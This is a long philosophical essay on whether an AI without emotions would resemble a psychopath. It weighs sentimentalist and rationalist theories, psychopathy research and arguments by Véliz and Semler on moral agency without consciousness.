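# Would an AI without emotions be an artificial psychopath? The dispute between moral sentimentalists and rationalists

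## The argument that a machine without feelings would be a psychopath

Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement, or the motive to act on it, depends on emotion. Moral rationalists think that reason alone can tell an agent what is right and move the agent to do it. Philosophers have argued over the two views since the eighteenth century, for most of that time thinking only of human beings. If the sentimentalists are right, a machine that feels nothing could recite moral rules, and even follow them, while lacking something that morality requires. Some philosophers have compared such a machine to a human psychopath.

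Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, compared robots without emotions to psychopaths in 2010. He observed that, on the standard view, emotions require consciousness, mental states and feelings, which the robots of the day lacked. Engineers could at most program a robot to follow rules. Coeckelbergh called such a robot "psychopathic" and expected it to be dangerous because it would lack full moral agency. He repeated the warning in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015), arguing that a military robot without emotions would have no true moral capacity and would therefore pose a great moral threat. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* (2014), DeBaets also rejected rule-following as a basis for moral agency in machines and included empathy among the requirements.

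Coeckelbergh did not give up on moral robots, though. People cannot see into one another's minds either. He had already pointed out in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) that people blame each other based on how they appear, and that even a court deciding whether a defendant acted freely can judge only from outward signs. If human morality relies this much on appearances, a robot that learned to appear emotional might be good enough to admit into social life, even if it felt nothing.

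Making robots appear to have emotions is a rather strange remedy for psychopathy. Clinicians recognise psychopaths partly by their superficial charm and skill at manipulation, so a psychopath may be the very person who shows the right emotion at the right moment. Coeckelbergh could reply that a psychopath's act eventually breaks down, and that nobody could complain about a robot whose act never did. Perhaps so, but then we would be judging the robot entirely by its conduct, and it is no longer clear why its emotions, real or apparent, mattered.

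### The argument in steps

With its premises numbered, the argument runs as follows.

1. Moral competence requires moral emotions, meaning emotions tied to right and wrong or to others' welfare, such as guilt, remorse, indignation and compassion.
2. Psychopaths, who lack these emotions, show what happens to moral competence without them.
3. Machines feel nothing.
4. So a machine that follows moral rules is like a psychopath.

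The argument uses psychopaths as evidence for its claim about moral emotions. They support that claim only if the missing emotions cause their moral failings, rather than, say, impulsiveness or bad reasoning. The argument also claims that machines feel nothing, which is a little stronger than anyone can prove. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, says more cautiously that there is not currently enough evidence that AI has consciousness or sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain).

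A bigger difficulty is that "moral competence" can mean several things. Someone who calls a machine a psychopath may mean that it cannot make genuine moral judgements, that its judgements cannot move it to act, that it cannot be responsible for what it does, or that it will be dangerous. These problems can occur separately in ordinary life. A man can know that he ought to visit his father in hospital and feel no pull to go. A toddler with a pair of scissors is dangerous but not responsible for what he does.

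### Psychopathy, empathy and the moral/conventional distinction

Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by shallow emotion, manipulation, a lack of empathy and remorse, and often antisocial conduct. Most studies of offenders measure it with psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total of up to 40. Researchers in North America usually count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy.

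Nerantzi lists all the items, and three of them concern missing moral feeling quite directly: lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, and callousness or lack of empathy. Others cover pathological lying, proneness to boredom, impulsivity, juvenile delinquency, many short-term marriages and the variety of a person's crimes. Because the three emotional items contribute at most 6 of the 40 points, someone could in principle score nothing on them and still reach 30, while someone with no remorse at all could fall far short. A high score alone therefore doesn't show which trait lies behind a person's moral failings.

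Empathy can also be divided into affective empathy, which is sharing what another person feels, and cognitive empathy, which is working out what they feel without sharing it. A swindler needs plenty of cognitive empathy to know when a victim is growing suspicious, but does better without affective empathy. Psychopaths are usually thought to have this same combination, which invites the comparison with machines, since software can label a message as sad without feeling sad.

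Many psychologists have used the moral/conventional distinction, which comes from the work of Elliot Turiel, to tell whether a person who condemns an act is making a moral judgement or repeating what other people say. Suppose a school forbids talking in class and hitting other children. If the teacher announces that both are now allowed, talking stops being wrong but hitting is still wrong. The rule against talking is conventional, because its force comes from the authority behind it, and the rule against hitting is moral. *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers, 2022) reviews studies which found that children draw this distinction from the age of three. They also tend to rate moral transgressions as more serious, and to think that conventional rules, but not moral ones, may properly differ from place to place.

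On one common interpretation, a person who cannot draw this distinction makes moral judgements only in inverted commas, repeating other people's moral views without sharing them. Critics of rule-following machines have something similar in mind.

### What reason can do: Hume and Kant

The idea that an unfeeling agent could do no more than recite moral rules goes back to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He divided reasoning into demonstration, which deals with relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning, which discovers causes and effects from experience. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without that want the total would not move him to do anything. Likewise, learning that one thing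 causes another does not move an agent who cares about neither. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" because he thought we use it to find the means to ends that come from our passions. He accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. In his view, any fault in a person with that preference would lie in what the person cares about, rather than in their reasoning.

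Later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume turned this into an argument about morality. Moral distinctions influence what people do, and reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. Reason is still needed to establish the facts of a case. But on this view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains, purely rational beings without feelings could not understand the difference between virtue and vice. The modern argument is nearly the same, with a machine in place of those beings.

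The argument works only if "emotion" means the same thing when philosophers require it of moral agents as when they deny it to machines. Hume's "passions" included calm desires as well as felt emotions. These desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, stir the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. Eggers likewise uses "emotion" for all non-cognitive states of mind, including desires, and suggests that this broad usage may be typical of the classic sentimentalists. If moral competence requires emotion in this broad sense, it requires desires but perhaps not much feeling. A machine that feels nothing might still have something that functions as a desire.

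The rationalists Hume attacked thought reason could do far more. Samuel Clarke held that denying that it is wrong to kill an innocent person is as irrational as denying that three times three is nine. Rationalists could also point to the poor reputation of emotions. As Bagnoli recalls in *Introduction*, envy and jealousy are names of vices, and virtues such as temperance consist partly in resisting what one feels.

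Immanuel Kant gave the rationalist position its best-known form in the 1780s. He held that reason itself supplies the moral law, which binds every rational being whatever it wants. The law tells an agent to act only on principles that the agent could also will as laws for everyone. Someone who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises or lend money on them. Kant also held that recognising the law can move a person to obey it. He allowed for a feeling of respect for the law, but took reason to be its source. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but who helps them because it is his duty. Kant thought such help had a moral worth that the help of a naturally sympathetic man lacks. In *Sentimentalism*,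 Kauppinen (2012) presents the sentimentalist view that ethics starts from human reactions of admiration and outrage, and needs no law binding on all rational creatures.

For a Kantian, a lack of emotion does not make an agent a psychopath. But the rule-following robot still falls short of Kant's moral agent, who sets its own moral law by reasoning about which principles could hold for everyone. The robot only follows rules that someone else wrote. A Kantian and a Humean could therefore agree that the robot is not a moral agent but disagree about what it lacks.

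### Three kinds of sentimentalism

Sentimentalists disagree about what role emotion plays in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates claims about what explains moral thoughts, what they consist in, what makes them true and how people come to know them. These claims are logically independent. Three accounts of moral judgement matter most for the argument about machines.

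Jesse Prinz holds that emotions constitute moral judgements. On his view, to believe that an act is wrong is to disapprove of it, and disapproval is emotional. A person can calmly say that murder is wrong, but only because she is disposed to feel something about murder. As Eggers reconstructs the argument, Prinz claims that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, and that the best explanation is that moral judgements consist of emotions. Psychopaths are part of his evidence that emotions are necessary. In *Empirical resolutions to metaethical debates*, Prinz reports a study in which most participants relied more on a person's feelings than on the person's words when deciding what that person valued. He concedes that the result is limited, since the participants were far from unanimous and ordinary beliefs about moral judgement may be wrong. If Prinz's theory is right,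 a machine with no emotions and no disposition to have them makes no moral judgements, however good its answers. The reason is not a lack of empathy, since Prinz denies that moral disapproval requires feeling what anyone else feels. *In defense of empathy* (Passos-Ferreira, 2015) sets out this position in order to oppose it.

Shaun Nichols gives emotion a different role. People learn rules from their culture, and some of those rules forbid things that would upset them anyway, such as hurting someone. The emotion gives these rules a special force that a rule about school uniforms lacks. *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (May 2018) quotes Nichols's description of moral judgement as "grounded in affective response". An unfeeling machine could therefore have all the rules, but it would presumably lack whatever makes the rule against hitting depend on more than a teacher's authority.

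A third group, the neo-sentimentalists, holds that to judge an act wrong is to judge that certain emotions fit it, namely guilt in the person who did it and anger in others. Gert (2015) explains in *Moral sentimentalism* that views of this type tie moral judgement to whether an act merits an attitude, whereas older ones tied it to whether the act causes the attitude. One can judge that guilt would be fitting without feeling guilty, as people do when they are tired or numb with grief. So neo-sentimentalism rules out moral judgement in a machine without feelings only if nobody can understand what guilt is, or when it fits, without ever having felt an emotion. Nichols has objected, in *Sentimentalism naturalized*, that such accounts are too complex to describe everyday moral judgements. If that is right, they also hold the machine to a standard that most people don't meet.

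### What each conclusion would take

To show that an unfeeling machine cannot make moral judgements, a critic needs a theory such as Prinz's, or evidence that moral judgement fails without emotion. Bad behaviour is not such evidence. Eggers argues, in discussing psychopaths, that people's actions do not fully reveal their moral judgements unless those judgements always carry an overriding motive. Showing that people need emotions to learn morality is not enough either. May thinks that feelings may be necessary for normal moral development and for motivation, but not for mature moral judgement, and a machine might reach mature judgement in another way. Even Passos-Ferreira, who argues that humans cannot develop morally without empathy, limits the claim to humans and accepts that there could be moral systems without it.

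The conclusion that the machine would not be moved by its moral judgements rests on Hume's claim that reason alone cannot motivate action, and on the claim that nothing in a machine could take the place of a passion. Hume himself distinguished knowing virtue from conforming the will to it, and philosophers still disagree about how far the two can diverge. Moral internalists hold that anyone who recognises an obligation necessarily has at least some motive to fulfil it. They therefore cannot accept that nothing moves the machine without also accepting that it makes no moral judgements. Externalists hold that one can recognise an obligation and have no motive to fulfil it, so such a machine could make moral judgements and not care about them.

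On the standard account of responsibility, which Coeckelbergh summarised in 2009, a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong, and both require consciousness. Punishment makes sense only if it can cause the agent an unpleasant mental state. The agent need not feel guilt or compassion, so a psychopath might meet these conditions, while a machine might fail them simply because it is not conscious. Emotions become relevant if knowing right from wrong takes more than applying the concepts correctly. Carissa Véliz and Raffaele Rodogno both tie moral agency more closely to feeling, and Nerantzi leaves open whether responsibility requires moral emotions.

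Theories of moral judgement give least support to the conclusion that a machine without feelings would be dangerous. In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a person with no concern for anyone, more indifferent to happiness and misery than to two neighbouring shades of one colour. Offered a choice between the prosperity of nations and their ruin, this "fancied monster" would stand undecided, like the donkey in the old puzzle that cannot choose between two equally good options. He would be useless but would not attack anyone. Human psychopaths are dangerous because they want things, such as money or relief from boredom, and guilt does not hold them back. A machine without feelings lacks guilt, but it also lacks boredom and greed, unless its designers have given it goals that work in the same way.

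Coeckelbergh gives a better reason for worry when he points out the limits of "top-down" approaches to morality, which write principles into the machine in advance. Principles conflict, and no list of them covers every case. Emotions may help people notice what matters in such cases, and a military robot without that help could do terrible things while following its instructions exactly. A rationalist can share this worry, and we would learn more about it by testing how the robot behaves when its rules conflict than from a theory of what moral judgements consist in.

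## What studies of psychopaths show about emotion and moral judgement

Jesse Prinz holds that moral judgements consist of emotions. Psychopaths seem to be a counterexample, because they can say that murder is wrong while feeling very little about it. In 2006 Prinz argued that they support his view, because they do not believe that murder is wrong and have only picked up the way other people talk. In his account, their emotional blindness makes them morally blind, which is why morality does not move them. Larsen (2022), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, notes that this resembles a comparison the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley made in 1941. Cleckley described the psychopath as a sort of colour-blind man who repeats the right words and cannot realise that he does not understand them.

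Shaun Nichols used psychopaths as evidence against rationalism. If reason can tell people what is right and move them to do it, someone who reasons well should not be amoral. Yet psychopaths seem to reason about as well as anyone else, while they conspicuously lack an emotional response to other people's suffering. Zarpentine presses a similar argument against the rationalist Michael Smith, who thinks that moral reasons bind everyone only if fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. A psychopath who deliberates without error and still does not care would never come to want what the others want. Smith could reply that the psychopath is arrogant to hold out against everyone else's opinion. Zarpentine answers that nobody has shown that the rest of us would agree, and that where people have come to agree, as they did about slavery, sad stories may have done more than reasoning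 to bring them to agreement.

Both arguments depend on the assumptions that psychopaths' moral judgement is impaired and that their missing emotions cause the impairment. Psychologists can test the first assumption fairly directly.

### Why Prinz does not blame a lack of empathy

Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, rejects the natural assumption that empathy is the emotion psychopaths need. He argues that moral disapproval is usually a different emotion from the victim's. Someone who has just been robbed may feel vulnerable and despairing, while a bystander who condemns the robber feels angry. A bystander can also condemn a pickpocket whose victim feels nothing because she hasn't noticed the theft. And people condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it.

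Prinz thinks children can learn morality from ordinary punishment, without needing empathy. A girl who hits another child feels frightened when she is shouted at, sad when her parents send her to her room, and ashamed when other children shun her. She also copies the adults' outrage. She comes to associate hurting people with bad feelings, and may not think about the child she hit at all. Psychopaths feel abnormally little fear and sadness, so these lessons affect them less. Prinz thinks this probably explains more of their moral failure than their lack of empathy does.

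Prinz goes further and calls empathy a bad moral guide. People feel more empathy for those who resemble them, and it can lead them to move an appealing patient up a transplant list past others who have waited longer. On his account, then, an engineer who wanted to make a machine moral would do better to give it guilt and indignation than empathy.

### Blair's ten psychopaths

The most influential evidence that psychopaths fail to understand morality comes from a very small experiment. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten offenders in English prisons whom the PCL-R classified as psychopaths with ten other offenders. He described various transgressions and asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, and whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not distinguish moral from conventional transgressions.

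Blair's psychopaths treated conventional wrongs as if they were moral ones. They tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who permitted them (Levy 2013, *Psychopaths and blame*). Many writers get the direction of this result wrong. Zarpentine, for instance, concludes that psychopaths think of the moral "should" as most people think of the "should" of etiquette. This fits the popular picture of a psychopath as someone who sees morality as just a set of other people's rules.

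Blair's explanation was that these prisoners hoped for early release and may have wanted to show how seriously they now took every rule. He still thought that they had a real deficit. On his account, they did not empathise with victims, so they could not see that a victim's suffering is a reason not to hit someone even if a teacher allows it. They therefore could not tell which rules a reformed man would treat as special. The non-psychopathic offenders presumably wanted early release too, yet they distinguished moral from conventional rules, which supports Blair's explanation. But psychopaths are unusually prone to lying and manipulation, so they may just have exaggerated their respect for rules more than the others did. Levy adds that someone could take the answers at face value and conclude that psychopaths treat all rules as moral.

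Some philosophers rely on Blair's 1995 experiment, but its result depends on the answers of ten men, and Blair himself thought those answers were partly for show. He did not fully reproduce the result in later studies of adults and children. Larsen found that by May 2019 other authors had cited the original study 1,723 times and the two follow-ups 346 and 163 times.

### Can psychopaths tell moral wrongs from conventional ones?

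In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive for offenders to make themselves look good by calling every act morally wrong. They gave 109 offenders a list of transgressions, told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to decide which half. A psychopath who could tell which acts were morally wrong therefore had no reason to hide it. The total PCL-R score did not predict how accurately an offender sorted the list.

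This is a better experiment than Blair's, but Levy shows that the new instructions in effect asked offenders what most people think is wrong, whereas Blair asked prisoners what they themselves thought. An anthropologist can say which acts a tribe considers wrong without sharing its morality. The offenders also knew how many acts belonged in each group. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and a clever person could do well by noticing how others use moral words.

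May points out that offenders who scored higher for emotional deficits, or for antisocial traits, sorted the acts less accurately. This pattern was not visible in the total psychopathy scores.

Sinnott-Armstrong has since come to think that psychopaths do not judge as other people do. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he describes experiments that tested whether words for moral wrongs, such as "murder", automatically primed a negative response in prisoners. The words did so in prisoners low in psychopathy. In those high in psychopathy, the effect was much weaker or absent, though they responded normally to words for bad things that are not immoral. These responses occur in under a second, so they are hard to fake. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them.

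The experiment neatly avoids the problem of prisoners lying. But a rationalist need not accept that an automatic negative response is any part of a moral judgement. A judge who has sat through hundreds of murder trials might stop reacting to the word "murder" and still think murder is wrong.

### Judging an act and choosing it

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues gave such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people from outside prison, and found that the psychopaths judged them much as the other two groups did. In 2012, a team led by Michael Koenigs found a difference.

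The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave ten moral dilemmas to 102 French students. In one, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the reader could divert them into a room where a single patient is asleep. The students said whether this would be acceptable and whether they would do it. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits were no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable, but they were more likely to say they would make it. The emotional and interpersonal traits accounted for this, and every ten points on that part of the questionnaire raised the odds of choosing the sacrifice by roughly half.

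This is what we would expect if emotion matters for acting on moral judgements but not for making them. The evidence is rather thin, though. None of the students had a diagnosis of psychopathy, 91 of the 102 were women, and the effect of the total score only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The study also relied on what the students said they would do in hypothetical situations.

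Choosing a sacrifice that saves 53 people may not be a moral failing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, explain that a person may favour such a sacrifice because he cares more about the greater good or less about harming people, and responses to the usual dilemmas don't show which. Nor do they show whether someone who refuses is following a rule against killing or just prefers to do nothing. Gawronski's method varies each dilemma so that the rule sometimes requires action, and so that acting sometimes does more harm than good. Researchers who use it report that people with strong psychopathic traits conform less to moral norms, a difference that the usual dilemmas may have hidden.

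Even among offenders, the total psychopathy score can mislead. The 2021 study *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between offenders' total PCL-R scores and their moral decisions. When the researchers looked at the score's components separately, they found links in opposite directions.

### Causing fear without causing injury

Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, suspected that psychologists had been asking about the wrong kind of harm. Everybody has heard that it is wrong to injure people, so a psychopath could condemn an injury by repeating what he has been told. Frightening someone without hurting them is less familiar as a moral offence, and a person who doesn't mind fear might see nothing wrong with it.

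Two studies, with 39 and 51 participants, used stories in four versions. In one story, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him. He either sees it coming or has his back turned, and the rock either knocks him unconscious or just misses, as you intended. The versions therefore cover fear without injury, injury without fear, both and neither. People in the upper half for psychopathic traits condemned the injuries about as strongly as the others did, but they rated frightening the man as no worse than throwing the rock past him unseen. Their estimates of his fear were similar to everyone else's, so they did know that he would be frightened.

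This result is promising for sentimentalists because people with little feeling for fear recognise the wrongs they have a rule for but miss one they would have to appreciate for themselves. But the participants were mostly students, not offenders, and the difference appeared only when Cardinale and Marsh divided them into two halves. There was no steady relation between psychopathic traits and judgements about fear. In the second of these studies, the difference between the halves fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

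*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. Larsen thinks this analysis leaves open the possibility that psychopaths judge no differently from anyone else, which seems to go a little too far. Still, the difference is too small to count as the moral blindness that Prinz meant to explain.

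Sackris suggests in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that researchers have failed to find this blindness because there is no separate moral faculty that could be impaired. He thinks people judge murders and restaurants with the same general capacity, which could hardly fail for murders alone. He adds that brain scans have not identified a defect either. One review of 25 imaging studies found no reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, although an earlier review covering 16 of the same publications had found reduced activity there.

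### Shallow emotion is not missing emotion

Larsen thinks sentimentalists made the wrong prediction. Psychopaths have emotions, but weaker ones than other people. Patients whose brain damage leaves them unable to process emotion at all lose the impulse to do much of anything, which does not happen to psychopaths. Larsen compares psychopaths to people with poor eyesight, who see the same things as everyone else but less sharply.

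On this view, a psychopath who hears about a case of bullying feels slight disapproval, which is enough for him to tell a psychologist that bullying is wrong and that it is worse than talking in class. A sentimentalist should therefore expect him to pass most of the tests run so far. He should still differ from other people in how wrong he thinks bullying is, but Larsen says that nobody has tested this directly.

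Cardinale and Marsh's results may contain a hint of it. Participants rated how acceptable various acts were on a seven-point scale, and those with more psychopathic traits found all the acts more acceptable, including a supposedly neutral one, throwing a rock just past a stranger's head. Cardinale and Marsh subtracted this general leniency before comparing the groups on fear and injury, but if Larsen is right, it was itself worth studying.

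His proposal does make sentimentalism harder to test. If a psychopath feels everything at half strength, he may rank and describe wrongs in the usual way, and no questionnaire would reveal the difference. Larsen also admits that the standard checklist does not reliably pick out people whose emotions are all shallow. The proposal weakens the argument from psychopaths to machines even more. People with weak emotions cannot show what would happen to moral judgement with no emotions at all, so Prinz and critics of unfeeling machines lose their best human example.

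### Bad reasoning as an alternative explanation

May raises a different objection, based on his distinction between moral development and mature judgement. Psychopathy begins in childhood, so a psychopath's poor grasp of morality may show only that his moral development was impaired. A small child cannot attend to everything or follow a long argument, but compassion and guilt direct her attention to a crying playmate long before she could work out why the playmate matters. An adult may no longer need that help. May cites evidence that when adults suffer damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, they mainly lose moral motivation and keep their moral judgement.

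If that is right, it is a problem for Prinz, who holds that moral judgement requires at least a disposition to feel something. But the patients' judgement may not be fully intact. Tassy and colleagues mention work in which such patients were unusually willing to endorse sacrificing one person to save many. The patients also had decades of normal emotion before the injury and may still have some emotion now.

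Rationalists have also attacked Nichols's assumption that psychopaths reason well. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, the kind that guides action, so rationalists can explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also finds the evidence compatible with rationalism. Psychopaths are impulsive and easily distracted, learn badly from punishment and overestimate their own abilities. May retells a story that illustrates how badly they can pursue their own aims. A psychopath broke into a house and beat up the old man who lived there because he would not stop screaming. The burglar then lay down to rest, and the police woke him.

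The story shows poor planning as well as cruelty, but the poor planning does not obviously explain the cruelty. Many impulsive people ruin their own lives and still feel terrible about harming others. A sentimentalist can also reply that some of the bad reasoning comes from weak emotion, since a person who hardly fears punishment will learn little from it. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists should accept much of this. He argues that they have a better defence, which is that feelings help people respond to reasons. Morality could then still be a matter of reason, but this defence would give little support to the idea that a machine could be moral without feeling anything.

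### The comparison with autism

Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy, as psychopaths do, yet many of them are conscientious moral agents. She inferred that a lack of empathy cannot be what makes psychopaths amoral. She thought that autistic people, unlike psychopaths, care about acting on reasons and doing their duty, which she called reverence for reason. She concluded that this reverence is enough for moral agency, even without empathy.

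Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, replies that autistic people and psychopaths lack different things. Autistic people often struggle with cognitive empathy, but their affective empathy is largely intact. The reverse is true of psychopaths. Bollard describes an autistic boy of fourteen who got separated from his family on a day trip and walked ten miles back to their hotel. He didn't realise that they would be worried, which is different from not caring whether they were.

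The experiments Bollard cites fit this reading. When parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer, autistic children were less likely than others to notice. Those who did notice reacted emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children did. In another study, autistic people had trouble telling what people in photographs were feeling, but responded as strongly as anyone else once the researchers told them.

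The evidence on autism only partly supports Bollard. Prinz cites a study in which autistic people scored lower than others on six measures of empathy and higher on personal distress. Someone upset by a picture of an injured child may not be sharing what the child feels. But even on that interpretation, autistic people have strong emotions, and Prinz never thought that the emotions behind morality had to be empathetic. Nichols has used autism to support sentimentalism, because autistic children can draw the moral/conventional distinction despite their difficulty in understanding other minds.

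Bollard also doubts that reverence for reason can motivate moral action without feeling. An autistic person who works out her duty by careful reasoning may do so because other people's pain matters to her once she knows about it. Kennett could answer that duty itself moves her, and that she would do the same if she did not care about their pain. The case of autistic people cannot settle this disagreement because, on Bollard's evidence, they do care about other people's pain.

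## Whether a machine could understand and act on moral reasons without feeling

Every human being feels something, so neither psychopaths nor autistic people can show whether reason alone is enough for moral agency. A machine without feelings would be a cleaner test. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that such a machine would not be a moral agent.

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz imagines zombies giving to charity, insulting people and betraying them, without ever feeling pleasure, pain or guilt. She holds that they would not be moral agents, though they could do a great deal of good and harm. The weather can do both too, and nobody thinks it is a moral agent. She thinks algorithms are in much the same position as zombies, since they now help to decide who gets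 a job or goes to jail but feel nothing.

### Understanding pain without having felt it

Véliz calls her view Humean. A person who considers hurting someone imagines the result, remembers what pain is like and flinches. Because she remembers pain, she understands what she would be doing to the other person, and the flinch helps to stop her. A being that has never felt pain or pleasure has nothing to remember, so in Véliz's view it cannot understand what it means to inflict pain. She also thinks it cannot value anything, and that its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

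Véliz argues that a moral agent must have felt something, though not every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. Barbosa and Costa (2024), in *The heart of an AI*, reach a similar conclusion through Adam Smith, who thought that we can judge another person's resentment only by our own.

Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. It might just be obeying a request. But a zombie by definition behaves as we do, so it would move faster if she screamed, and would watch where it stepped afterwards. It would also get off a dog's paw, where there is no request to obey. Its behaviour depends on the pain of others in all the ways ours does. Véliz therefore has to show that knowing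 what pain is like is part of responding to pain, and not just how people usually come to care about it.

The woman can also ask the zombie to get off her foot because the foot is hers, and this reason would hold even if the foot were numb. Véliz's argument is strongest for cruelty and much weaker for wrongs such as rigging an election, which people can understand without thinking about pain.

### Programmed systems and language models

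Some of Véliz's premises are not about feeling. She says nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because people can only program it. If a robot offers to carry a woman's shopping, her tired arms are part of an instruction to the robot rather than a reason for it to help. Véliz also describes algorithms that find customers for expensive American colleges whose diplomas are worth little to employers. The algorithms search for people in poor areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements, and they cannot ask whether this is right or look for more ethical work.

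This fairly describes the systems she was discussing in 2021, such as chess programs, hiring software and self-driving cars, but it does not fit current language models very well. Engineers train these models on vast amounts of text and do not write their answers in advance. A model asked for an advertisement aimed at desperate people may refuse and explain why. If a user points out that a plan would hurt somebody, the model can change the plan in a way that depends on what the user said.

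Véliz could reply that training produced this behaviour, just as programming produced the behaviour of older systems. But parents and teachers also shape much of how people behave. It would be more worrying if a model gave in to bad arguments as easily as to good ones, because it would then be responding to pressure rather than to reasons. Researchers can test for that without first settling whether the model feels anything.

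Véliz uses psychopaths to answer people who think that algorithms merely need more intelligence. Psychopaths are as intelligent as other people, and some are more so, yet in her view they cannot appreciate morality. The evidence that they cannot is weaker than she assumes. Psychopaths are also an awkward example for her because they can feel pleasure and pain. She answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and suggests that psychopaths may be somewhat less sentient than other people, since those who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Even if that is right, the example supports her claim that intelligence is not enough, but not her claim that moral agency requires sentience.

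### Semler's robot

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who can give a robot any ability except phenomenal consciousness. Semler argues that the team could still build a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

The robot would first have to be able to act. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any craving for it. Semler concludes that action does not require consciousness.

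These examples show that conscious people have some beliefs and desires they do not feel, but not that something that had never felt anything could have beliefs and desires. To support that second claim, Semler relies on the leading theories of belief, which define belief by what it represents or how it affects behaviour. Someone who rejects those theories can reject this step of the argument.

The robot would also need moral concepts. Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that it could not have the concept "morally wrong", because using it correctly requires understanding when certain emotions are justified. He compared the robot to a blind woman who uses a device to identify the light frequency of anything she touches. She could apply the word "red" correctly and draw most of the conclusions sighted people draw, but she would not grasp why some colours seem calm or happy, because that depends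 on how they look. Rodogno thought that someone without moral emotions likewise cannot grasp certain aspects of wrongness.

Semler replies that denying the blind woman the concept "red" is too strict. She can learn that blue calms people, and from knowing that blood and fire are red, she might work out that red suggests anger. Semler also mentions Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about what Mary learns when she first sees something red, but they generally assume that she already had the concept.

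Similarly, Semler's robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. Its other knowledge seems enough for it to have the concept, but Rodogno could still ask how the robot would handle a wrong that nobody had described to it. The blind woman guessed well about red and anger, but she might not always do so. Semler calls it an open empirical question whether engineers could build an unfeeling system that uses "morally wrong" correctly.

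### Responding to reasons and understanding them

Semler divides responding to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose a man can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He must notice the danger, treat it as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his decision when the reasons change. A machine could do these things without feeling anything. Véliz says that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason. Semler answers that if we learned that someone's feelings had played no part in her many flexible moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

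Understanding moral reasons is harder than finding the right answers, which someone could look up in a moral rulebook without knowing why they were right. Semler uses Alison Hills's account, on which a person who understands why something is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to say about similar cases. Neither ability obviously requires experience. Véliz would object that a being needs at least some experience of pleasure or pain before it can understand harm. Semler doubts that such experience explains the understanding. A woman does not understand depression just because she has been sad, and a depressed friend might resent her for saying that she did. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

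The octopus example seems to me to support Véliz better, because we know what our own suffering is like and may well be relying on that when we worry about the octopus. Semler admits that the people in these examples are all conscious, and that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the case for the robot is partly speculative.

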